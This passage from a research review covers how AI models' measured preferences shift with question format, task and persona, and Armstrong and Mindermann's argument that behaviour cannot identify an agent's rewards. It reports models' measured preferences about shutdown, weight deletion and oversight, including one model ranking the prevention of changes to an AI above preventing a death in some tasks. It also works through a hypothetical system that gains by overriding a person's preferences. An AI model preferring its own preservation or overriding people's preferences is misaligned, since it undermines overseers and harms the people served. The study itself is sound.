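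The models showed preferences even between numbers such as 418 and 730, where few people would expect one. All five chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons, averaged over the paraphrases and both orders. They also favoured names that were popular in 2020. Some other preferences appeared only with certain wordings. Asking which item the model would "select first", for example, might favour names early in the alphabet, but Blumer and colleagues usually found no obvious reason for a paraphrase's effect.

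### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice gives the observer an answer even when the model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of forcing a choice by letting 24 models decline. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to compare 16 values in pairs, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served some of the values, and counted a choice as a win for the values it served and a loss for the others.

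This gave two rankings of the 16 values for each model. The researchers compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In some versions the model had to choose, while in others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The last column of the table shows whether the two rankings agreed more closely for more capable models, based on the 16 models with a score on a general capability index.

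| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Its correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| May decline | Must choose | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

An observer could report that Llama 3.1 405B mostly acts on its stated values or that it hardly does, depending on whether the abstract questions let it avoid choosing.

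Part of the pattern arises because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. Suppose a model has a real priority in half of the abstract comparisons and none in the rest. If it has to choose every time, its arbitrary picks count as much as its real priorities and add noise to the ranking. Letting it answer "it depends" removes that noise, so the correlation rises even though the model's priorities haven't changed.

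The same filter makes a model's ranking unreliable when the model gives neutral answers too often. In the abstract comparisons, models were neutral between 48% and 100% of the time, and some small Mistral models were also neutral in nearly all of the dilemmas. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral 98% of the time would leave only 60 dilemmas from which to rank 16 values. A ranking based on so few dilemmas is mostly chance, so its correlation with anything else will tend towards zero.

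The answers that remain may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a model puts privacy above creativity but says "it depends" when privacy is compared with any other value. Privacy has then won the only comparison that counts for it, so it would rank above truthfulness even if truthfulness had won twelve comparisons and lost one. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that these models act against their stated values. "It depends" is often a sensible reply when asked to choose between privacy and protection in general, and someone with firm values might give it too.

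Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. A few small models became more consistent, but many models became less consistent, including every Claude model. This could mean that the stated rankings weren't guiding the choices in the first place. But the researchers told the models to compare only the highest-ranked value on each side, which is a crude way to resolve a dilemma that involves several values, so a model might have had good reason to depart from the instruction.

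### Fifteen outcomes, asked about in five ways

Published studies disagree about whether models have coherent preferences. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and subject they tested. The studies had used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a preprint from a research sprint on digital minds, Hung (2026) kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the way of asking.

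The 15 outcomes concerned the model itself, and included shutdown, the deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), human oversight and repetitive work. Hung put them to eight models in five formats, five times each:

- a forced choice between two described states, with the wording from *Utility Engineering*;
- a points game in which the model is told to collect as many points as it can, and one option carries a cost that increases on a numerical scale until the model stops taking the points;
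- the same game with the cost described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another;
- a request to predict which of two states the model would choose.

Hung then separated differences between models that hold across formats from those that depend on the combination of model and format. One model's stronger aversion to shutdown, for example, is the first kind if it appears in every format and the second if it appears only in some. The first kind had a variance of 0.028 and the second 0.196, so 0.196/(0.196 + 0.028), or 87.6%, of the variance between models depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average and exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty.

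The 87.6% figure is based on five of the eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method needs a score for every combination, and the other three models didn't provide one. Hermes often ran out of space or gave answers in the wrong form, Llama 3.1 70B also lost some scores, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered exactly zero to every scored question about exchange rates. The figure stayed between 78% and 93% when any one of the five models or any one format was left out.

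The 87.6% covers only the differences between models, so it isn't the share of a model's preferences that comes from the question. It leaves out any preference the models all share, such as a common dislike of some outcome. The five models largely agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between their average rankings of the outcomes. Hung's published components allow a rough correction for this. Variation that stays the same across formats, including what the models share, makes up 20.6% of the total, variation that changes with the format makes up 48.3%, and the rest is random variation between repetitions. On this broader measure, the format accounts for about 70% of the variation that isn't random.

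The formats fell into groups that gave similar rankings. Rankings from the forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points games correlated at 0.86. The forced-choice rankings correlated at 0.01 with those from the numerical points game and −0.29 with those from the verbal one. With only 15 outcomes, the true correlation behind the 0.01 could be as high as about 0.5. Hung also had to write part of the verbal game himself and can't completely rule out a reversed scale there, which would explain the negative correlation. Still, both correlations are far below the 0.99 between the forced choice and self-prediction.

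The points games may also measure how well a model follows instructions, since a model told to collect as many points as possible may carry on whatever it thinks of the downside. If so, the formats give different results partly because they measure different things. Choosing a bet and pricing it may likewise measure different things in people.

Hung calculated how reliably the design could reproduce a model's distinctive ranking of the outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.348 with five formats and five repetitions. Doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

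Differences between models were much more reliable for some outcomes than the average. Reliability was 0.894 for human oversight and 0.769 for criticism. Hung found no stable differences between models for weight deletion, loss of memory between conversations, reduced computing power or the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. As Hung notes, this doesn't mean the models are indifferent to these outcomes. For weight deletion, agreement between the models can't explain the result, because their answers varied a great deal from format to format.

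### The task around the question, and personas

People rarely ask a model for its preferences in isolation. In Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues' *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), five models made more than 1.2 million choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Part of the study used 50 outcomes and fitted the same kind of utilities as Mazeika and colleagues.

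The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two tasks by more than chance would explain. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. Noise would produce some of that gap even if the true rate stayed the same, since the highest of five noisy estimates is always above the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other conditions.

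These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. On a list that runs from nuclear war to a small debt, the extreme outcomes keep the overall correlation high even when neighbouring outcomes swap ranks. Rewording the question also had less effect than changing the task. When Llama 3.3 70B compared countries in a separate test, paraphrases produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changes of task did so in 37%. A check that only rewords the question would therefore miss most of the variation.

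The task may change what the model is trying to do, though. A video script, for example, is supposed to express the views of the person who will read it out. To learn what the model prefers, an observer would need to separate a change in its preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, which Trhlik and colleagues don't do.

Personas produce larger changes. Mazeika and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to tell Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities inferred from its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those from its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those from its answers as Donald Trump. It would be a mistake to treat these preferences as the model's own, since it was told to impersonate someone, but it isn't obvious why the preferences it expresses as a helpful assistant would be any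 more its own.

Personas also do not reliably make models resemble the people they are meant to represent. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), adding a persona moved more models away from people's actual rates of following cultural norms than towards them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether prompts can make models represent particular cultures and whether a model's measured cultural leaning comes from the model or from the design of the test. They concluded that surveys of models have serious limits and need systematic checks.

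### Do newer models depend less on the question?

Order effects have not consistently disappeared in newer models, although Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* that they became rarer as models got larger. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 are both newer than any model in that study, and both showed strong order effects, while Fable 5's choice followed the options' content rather than their order on the dilemma described earlier. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar spread among 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term rewards. Some changed their choices by more than 20 percentage points across eight framings of the scenario, and others barely changed.

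More capable models may be more sensitive to the surrounding task. Trhlik and colleagues found significant changes of rank in 33% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of their five models, and in 12% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. But the average outcome moved about as far in both, by 2.6 places in Sonnet and 2.7 in Llama. The difference in percentages is probably due in part to Sonnet answering more consistently within each task, which makes a change easier to detect. Exchange rates did vary more in Sonnet, by a median factor of 3.7 compared with 1.7 in Llama.

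### Blurred preferences or manufactured ones?

One conclusion is that models have preferences but poor measurement obscures them. Llama 3.1 405B's rise from 0.2 to 0.7 supports this, because filtering out weak answers revealed a ranking that also predicted its choices in dilemmas. The stable ordering of very good and very bad outcomes across tasks supports it too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work that partly supports this conclusion, in which models' measured preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

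The other conclusion is that the method of questioning produces much of what it appears to measure. If random error were blurring the results, repeating the questions should reduce the blur. In Hung's data repetition barely helped, and each family of formats kept producing its own ranking. A defender of fixed preferences can again reply that each format has a separate bias, but nobody can test that reply until the biases are specified. A later section considers a model from October 2026 that estimates preferences and decision errors together.

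How much the question affects the measured preference seems to depend on the subject. When outcomes are as far apart as saving a life and owing money, the question is better described as blurring the preference, and an observer can use almost any sensible question. For exchange rates between lives, and for most of what models say about their own shutdown, deletion or memory, the format or the task changes the answer so much that a result from one prompt is little guide to the result from another. A good fit to a utility function doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the answers to one kind of question are consistent with each other.

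How models are questioned already matters in practice, because Anthropic committed in November 2025 to interviewing its models before retiring them and publishing their answers. Hung ran an interview written to that specification, but it produced transcripts instead of scores, so he couldn't compare the answers with those from the other five formats.

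## If everything an agent would do were known, would its preferences be known?

The experiments with people and language models all used a limited sample of answers, so more data might still settle what an agent wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong tests this possibility with an agent whose entire program the observer knows. The agent can press two buttons, B0 and B1, and an outside observer can press a third, X. The agent starts by pressing B0 every turn. If the observer presses X, the agent switches to B1, and if the observer presses X again, it switches back. After a large number of turns, the agent shuts off.

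Armstrong suggests three reward functions for this agent. It might want presses of B0, or it might want presses of B1. The third possibility is that X changes what it wants, so that pressing B0 earns a point when the observer has pressed X an even number of times, and pressing B1 earns a point when the number is odd. The table shows how the agent would score over ten turns if the observer pressed X after turns 4 and 7.

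| Turns | Presses of X so far | Button the agent presses | Points if it wants B0 | Points if it wants B1 | Points if X changes what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | B0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5–7 | 1 | B1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8–10 | 2 | B0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | 7 | 3 | 10 |

If the agent wants B0, X made it act against its wishes for three turns, which Armstrong likens to coercive brain surgery. If it wants B1, X briefly freed it from something like annoying social obligations. If X changes what it wants, the agent acted perfectly throughout. That doesn't favour the last reading, because any behaviour is perfect under some reward function. Further testing wouldn't help either, because under all three readings the agent would do the same thing after any given sequence of presses. X has the same role as the seductive question in Cake or Death.

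One commenter objected that the puzzle looks insoluble only because Armstrong left out the biology. If the agent becomes less fit, in the evolutionary sense, whenever X makes it press B1, then X has damaged it. Damaged agents make more mistakes, so it probably wanted B0 all along. If its fitness doesn't change, X has changed its tastes. This answer needs the added assumption that whatever lowers an agent's fitness damages it. That is doubtful for people, because it implies that someone who read a book and decided not to have children was damaged by the book.

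### Any reward fits any behaviour

In a 2018 NeurIPS paper, Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the puzzle. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and exactly how the environment responds to each action. The reward function can take any values between −1 and 1, and the planner can be anything. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. So knowing the agent's whole policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

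A planner that ignores the reward looks like a cheat, and anyone would reject it. But rejecting it means having a view about which planners are plausible, and the observer can't get that view from the behaviour. In probability terms, the chance of seeing π if the agent wants R is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and the observer can't calculate it without P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence. Suppose an observer considers only two planners, one that always picks the best option and one that always picks the worst, and thinks it equally likely that a simpler agent wants B0 or B1. The agent presses B0. If the observer began 99% sure that the agent was competent, it is now 99% sure that the agent wants B0. If it began at 50%, it stays at 50%, after one press or a million. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the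 case can establish what ought to be.

### How much an observer could lose

An observer that can't identify the reward might still hope to find a safe way of acting. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret. For a policy π and a reward function R, this is the best total that any policy could achieve under R, minus what π achieves. They take over a theorem that whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible:

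max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Under R, the regret of a policy is the best possible score minus the policy's score. Under −R, it is the policy's score minus the worst possible score, with both scores still measured by R. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst scores, so at least one is half the gap or more. Choosing the reward function with the widest gap gives the result.

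Suppose a system must press one of two buttons for somebody on each of ten turns, and knows only that one button is worth a point per press. If it commits to one reward and presses B0 every time, it loses either nothing or all 10 points. If it presses each button five times, it loses 5 points whichever button counts. No plan can guarantee a smaller loss, so the half in the theorem is the best that hedging can guarantee.

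The theorem concerns the worst case, without estimating how likely it is, and assumes that the observer treats every reward function as possible. It comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies agents that see a possibly false report of their reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits a sensor and registers the maximum reward. The reward for staying there may be false, but so may the reward for baking cakes instead. Everitt and colleagues found the theorem unsurprising, because once any falsification is possible, the reports have no connection with the truth. A referee pointed out that an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann proved essentially the same theorem, with the planner in place of the falsified report, and advised them to give more emphasis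 to their new argument about simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to define what it means to override someone's preferences. An action overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret by that function. In the button example, pressing X overrides the preferences of an agent that wants B0, but not those of an agent whose tastes X changes, so the observer has to choose a compatible pair before it can say whether an override took place. The definition has no natural zero, and failing to help someone become perfectly rational also counts as an override.

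A system unsure which pair is right may even have a reason to override the person. Suppose a rational person, left alone, would score 10 by their own reward function. The system could make them want something easier, on which they would score 100, while still scoring 9.5 by the original function. If the system assigns even a 1% probability to the new preference being genuine, the expected score from overriding is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is higher than the 10 from leaving the person alone. If the person makes mistakes, the system can raise the score even when it is certain what they want, by making them pursue it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism does not yet include ideas such as self-determination, which might count against doing so.

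### Ambiguities that a change of scene can resolve

Earlier work on IRL addressed ambiguity by observing the agent in different circumstances. Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning. She may enjoy the walk, or she may want the train. On a day without trains, the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. Their agent favours better actions but gives every action some chance, and the observer knows those chances exactly. With n situations and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation have to add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation, and the observer can fill them with any function v that says how good it is to be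 in each situation, counting everything that follows. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, γ is the weight it gives to the future, and T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. In the example of the woman walking to the station, the observer can't yet tell how much of the walk's value comes from walking and how much from being at the station. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can work this out, apart from a constant added to every reward, by seeing the same agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different values of γ.

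*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists have faced the same ambiguity since the 1990s. It also covers cases in which researchers reverse the problem by assuming the reward and inferring the beliefs. For example, if they assume that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and limit the form the player's beliefs can take, they can infer those beliefs from the player's choices.

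*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes further by letting the observer design the agent's environments, as a psychologist might rearrange a maze for a mouse. Each new environment rules out some reward functions, and Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough if the observer can arrange any consequences for the agent's actions. This leaves open only the choice of units and zero point, and the possibility that the agent wants nothing, which Amin and Singh don't count against their method.

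But all of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random slips. Suppose a mouse takes the shortest route to the cheese in every maze. It may be competent and want cheese as soon as possible, or it may want to avoid cheese for as long as possible and always pick the worst plan. These two kinds of mouse would take the same route in any maze, so no experiment on their behaviour can distinguish them. Unlike the earlier ambiguities, this one, which Armstrong and Mindermann identified, does not shrink with more data.

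### Does the simplest explanation win?

It seems contrived to explain a mouse's behaviour by saying that it hates cheese and always chooses badly. Researchers in other parts of machine learning deal with similar theorems, normally by favouring simple hypotheses, a practice known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that favouring simple hypotheses doesn't work for preferences.

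They first construct three compatible pairs that anyone can produce from any policy π, and call these pairs degenerate. The last column of the table shows what a system would do if it used each pair to try to serve an agent.

| What the agent wants | How it acts on what it wants | What a system serving it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | It follows π whatever the reward | Anything at all |
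| To follow π (1 for doing so, 0 otherwise) | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the agent, mistakes included |
| Not to follow π (−1 for following it, 0 otherwise) | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what the agent would do |

They also show how to turn any compatible pair into its opposite. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel. The mouse that hates cheese is an example.

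To compare the simplicity of these pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million alternating zeros and ones are simple in this sense, because a very short program can print them. A few extra instructions, which apply the planner to the reward, turn the shortest program for any compatible pair into a program for π. A few more turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. So if the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair is 10 million bits long and the extra instructions add 1,000, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,001,000 bits. By the same reasoning, the shortest programs for a pair and its opposite differ in length by at most the instructions needed to reverse the signs.

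This much is proved, but the proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the sensible pair is a single 0 and every alternative is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the extra instructions add no more than some small number of bits. With that definition the proof is almost immediate, and the substantive claim is that ordinary languages are reasonable. They argue for this convincingly by showing how little code the instructions need. Picking the action with the highest reward, for example, takes a loop and a comparison.

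Degenerate pairs can be nearly as short as the shortest pair and still be very unlikely. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so an explanation 1,000 bits longer is less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the sensible pair were the shortest, an observer using this rule would choose it over the degenerate pairs with near certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the shortest one. They argue for this but leave it as a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would already solve the problem. The referee who recognised the regret theorem had complained that the draft didn't justify this step, and gave a higher score after reading their explanation.

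They give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that a sensible account of someone's mistakes needs a lot of detail. For the experiment with social security numbers, it has to include how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price each person offers for each product, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians systematically explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice between gambles is rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A particular sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever decided what counts as a mistake, in addition to everything in the policy. The third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes for a very long time,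 and nobody has found one.

The conjecture isn't needed to show that opposite pairs are about equally simple. An instruction to choose the highest number is as long as one to choose the lowest, and a list of numbers is about as long as the same list with its signs reversed. There is no general reason for the sensible pair to be shorter than its opposite, so an observer that relied on simplicity alone might work against everything a person wants.

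Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting how long a program takes to run would penalise an agent that scores every possible action by whether π recommends it, because it has to run π once per action, but not an agent that wants nothing and just follows π, which takes no longer than π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and recognise π inside it. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help, because one part of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but the agent could still be described as wanting nothing in half of all situations and wanting to follow π in the rest. In his introduction to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah cautioned that the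 proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods that machine learning researchers use to keep models simple, though he thought it suggested that those methods would fail too.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that nobody can infer the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, much as the observer explains a policy by combining a planner with a reward. Physics has degenerate explanations too. The starting conditions might be an empty void, with a law that makes everything in history happen. Or the starting conditions might already contain all of history, and the laws might do nothing. Both explanations are only slightly longer than the simplest one, because they can use it to generate the history. The first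 implies that history would have gone on exactly as before even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Most philosophers of science wouldn't conclude that Occam's razor is therefore useless in physics.

Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are compatible with the sensible pair being the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. In that case, the shortest program for π would work by calculating what the person wants and how they pursue it. Each degenerate pair would have to contain that program and add something, so a search for the shortest explanation would find the sensible pair first. He thought none of the three arguments for the conjecture rules this out. A sensible pair can be very complicated and still be simpler than the alternatives. It contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy. Physicists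 haven't found a complete theory either, though many people still expect the true one to be simple.

Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, which corresponds to working out what a person would do. With unlimited data and computing power they could finish that job, but an observer with both would still have to decide which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he also distinguishes predicting people from learning what they want. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which requires separating laws from starting conditions.

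A law that ignores the starting conditions can be proved wrong by setting up new conditions and observing the result. The degenerate pairs can't be tested this way, because the policy already covers every situation and each pair matches it in all of them. The pairs differ in what they imply the agent would do if it stopped making mistakes. To test that, an experimenter would first have to know which of the agent's actions are mistakes.

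The same difference explains why opposite pairs matter. Kokotajlo pointed out that one can reverse signs in any theory so that the changes cancel, and that this doesn't trouble anyone elsewhere. For example, physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge without changing any prediction, and nobody decides what to build based on which charge is called positive. But a value learner acts on the sign of the reward, so the choice between opposite pairs determines whether it helps or harms people, even though both pairs make the same predictions.

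Armstrong also argued that a sensible pair should take longer to describe than the policy, because it contains enough information to work out how far each of a person's decisions falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs, that calculation is trivial, because the shortfall is always zero or always the same. He compared a sensible pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, and the policy to a file that unpacks into only one. The two-picture file has to be bigger unless there is a simple way of producing the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo thought this begged the question, since if his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the behaviour already contains both pictures. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that it needed support and that the failure to find any simple method counted against it.

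Shah agreed with Kokotajlo that simplicity alone would probably fail in physics too. But he thought that if it did work there, it would be because physics runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting conditions, whereas he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour. He also argued that many ways of splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes are about equally complex, so the chance that the right one is also the simplest is close to zero. Kokotajlo replied that even small differences in complexity matter, because a theory with an added twist is always longer than the theory without it. That reply works against rivals made by adding to the sensible split, but not against those that draw the line between wants and mistakes elsewhere, for example by treating the effect of an irrelevant number on the prices people offer as a taste for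 paying amounts close to a number they have just seen.

Kokotajlo didn't believe his own hypothesis. He suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a brain will probably have many components, and people will then have to debate which of them a system should serve and which it should improve on. But he gave an example in which simplicity seems to help. Suppose someone says that they care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives ineffectively. An observer can save the claim by excusing each failing separately, or can suppose that the person mainly wants to look caring, which explains all three failings. Many people would draw the second conclusion. Yet the same reasoning suggests that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to smoke and only wants to look as if they are trying, and most people would think that unfair to many smokers.

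Even proof that the sensible pair is the simplest wouldn't quite settle whether an observer should choose it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that there is no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and examines whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions. It discusses, among other work, a defence of Occam's razor as a good way to learn even if the truth is complicated. But a learner usually finds out when a simple hypothesis predicts badly, while an observer that has chosen the wrong compatible pair will never discover the mistake.

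### Looking inside the agent

An observer could know everything an agent would do without knowing how it works. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money, having worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he does have them. She seems to want the money if her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above half, and to want Bob to win if it estimates them from his behaviour and calls when they are below half.

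Reading an agent's program helps only if the observer knows what its parts stand for. The programs in the example have labels, such as one for the estimated chance of winning, but the parts of a brain don't. Watching Alice play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards would normally reveal what she wants too, but only to an observer who assumes that she will then act to get it. Some programs contain nothing that would reveal a preference. The button agent's program is a rule for switching between buttons and includes no estimate of anything, so reading it doesn't help the observer choose between the three rewards.

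### Would a few obvious constraints be enough?

The most practical objection came from a commenter on Armstrong's post, who granted that some assumptions are necessary but denied that this is a serious obstacle, because there are many obvious ones to choose from. His example was that he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich that morning, when he could have stabbed himself. The opposite of any sensible reward implies that he wanted to stab himself, and a reward that is always zero implies that he didn't mind which he did. This one example therefore seems enough to rule out both, along with many other absurd rewards.

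Armstrong agreed that such assumptions exclude the pairs on his list, and he told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the degenerate ones. But he worried that many other pairs are only slightly less absurd, and that by the time the observer has added enough information to exclude them all, it will have written out the sensible pair by hand. The commenter disagreed. He argued that each assumption removes a whole region of possible rewards, and he saw no reason why the remaining uncertainty should be large.

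He then proposed collecting examples of things people do and things they avoid, and looking for a planner and a reward that score well on four criteria: together they predict the behaviour, the reward is higher for what people do than for what they avoid, the planner is simple, and the reward is simple. Nobody in the discussion tested this method. The second criterion is a mild version of the assumption that people are rational, so it favours interpreting mistakes as things people want, and only the preference for a simple reward counteracts this.

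Another commenter suggested requiring that people be much better than chance at getting what they want, but noted that the search would then tend to settle on things people pursue as a means to something else. For example, someone who saves all their life to retire early is very good at accumulating money, and a reward for money is simple. A further reply was that people's actions may be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. If so, an observer that assumed people are better than chance at getting what they want would be pushed towards concluding that they want that future.

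In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong says that his theorem matters but doesn't show that nobody can know anything about what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a system to grasp the categories and then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. Without the examples, those texts don't help, because a system that assumes people are rational can treat every sentence in them as something the author had a motive for writing. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is more like a taste than like, say, hindsight bias, so a system could learn the labelled cases and still sort new ones wrongly.

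In the button agent's case, an obvious assumption can help the observer, but it can also mislead. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent gets what it wants on at least half of its turns. An agent that preferred B1 would have got what it wanted on only three of the ten turns in the table, so the observer can rule out that preference. The two remaining readings differ only on turns 5, 6 and 7. If a system now has to press the buttons for the agent, with X pressed at the same times, it can lose at most 3 points by choosing the wrong reading, whereas before it could have lost all 10. The bound on regret no longer applies in its original form, because it relied on every reward being possible.

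If the observer had instead pressed X just once, after turn 2, the agent would have pressed B0 twice and B1 eight times, and the same assumption would have ruled out the preference for B0. The agent's program and the assumption about its competence are the same in both cases. The observer reaches a different conclusion only because it pressed X at a different time.

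## What can be inferred from an agent that is still learning what it wants?

IRL usually assumes that people know from the start how much they like each option, which makes them similar to the button agent with its one fixed program. The film viewer in the first section doesn't know this yet. Suppose this viewer joins a film service and, to find out what they like, watches six comedies, three dramas and one thriller before discovering their taste for thrillers. An observer who applies the usual noisy choice rule to these ten films infers that exp(β(R(comedy) − R(thriller))) equals 6, and therefore that the viewer prefers comedies by about 1.8/β. Even after the discovery, the viewer would have to watch five more thrillers in a row before the observer rated the two genres equally.

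This misreading can leave an observer with a worse estimate than it started with. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated people choosing repeatedly among four options whose chances of success they didn't know. An observer saw five choices by each person and assumed that the person already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped. For three of the five learning strategies simulated, the observer gave the true chances less weight after seeing the choices than before. An observer with the right model of each strategy improved on its starting guess in all five cases, though only barely in two.

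A longer record doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a learner finding its way around a small grid. After 181 runs, an observer who assumed that the learner's policy never changed gave the true reward function, one of 25 candidates, a probability barely above the initial 4%. The earliest runs misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them. But after rehearsal, people who have settled on one option no longer show how much they like the others.

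### A learner and a predictor

Abdel Sadek and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to prove what an observer can and can't infer from an agent that is still learning what it wants. In each round, a learner chooses an action and finds out its reward. A predictor sees the action but not the reward, then guesses the reward function. The predictor can't ask questions or decide what the learner tries. The true reward function stays the same, and only the learner's knowledge of it changes.

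They consider two models of the learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose total regret can grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret here is how much the learner has lost compared with taking the best action every round. For example, a learner's total regret might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so its average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The other model is a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy. It applies the noisy choice rule to its current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the true rewards over time, but β stays fixed, so the learner keeps taking worse actions some of the time.

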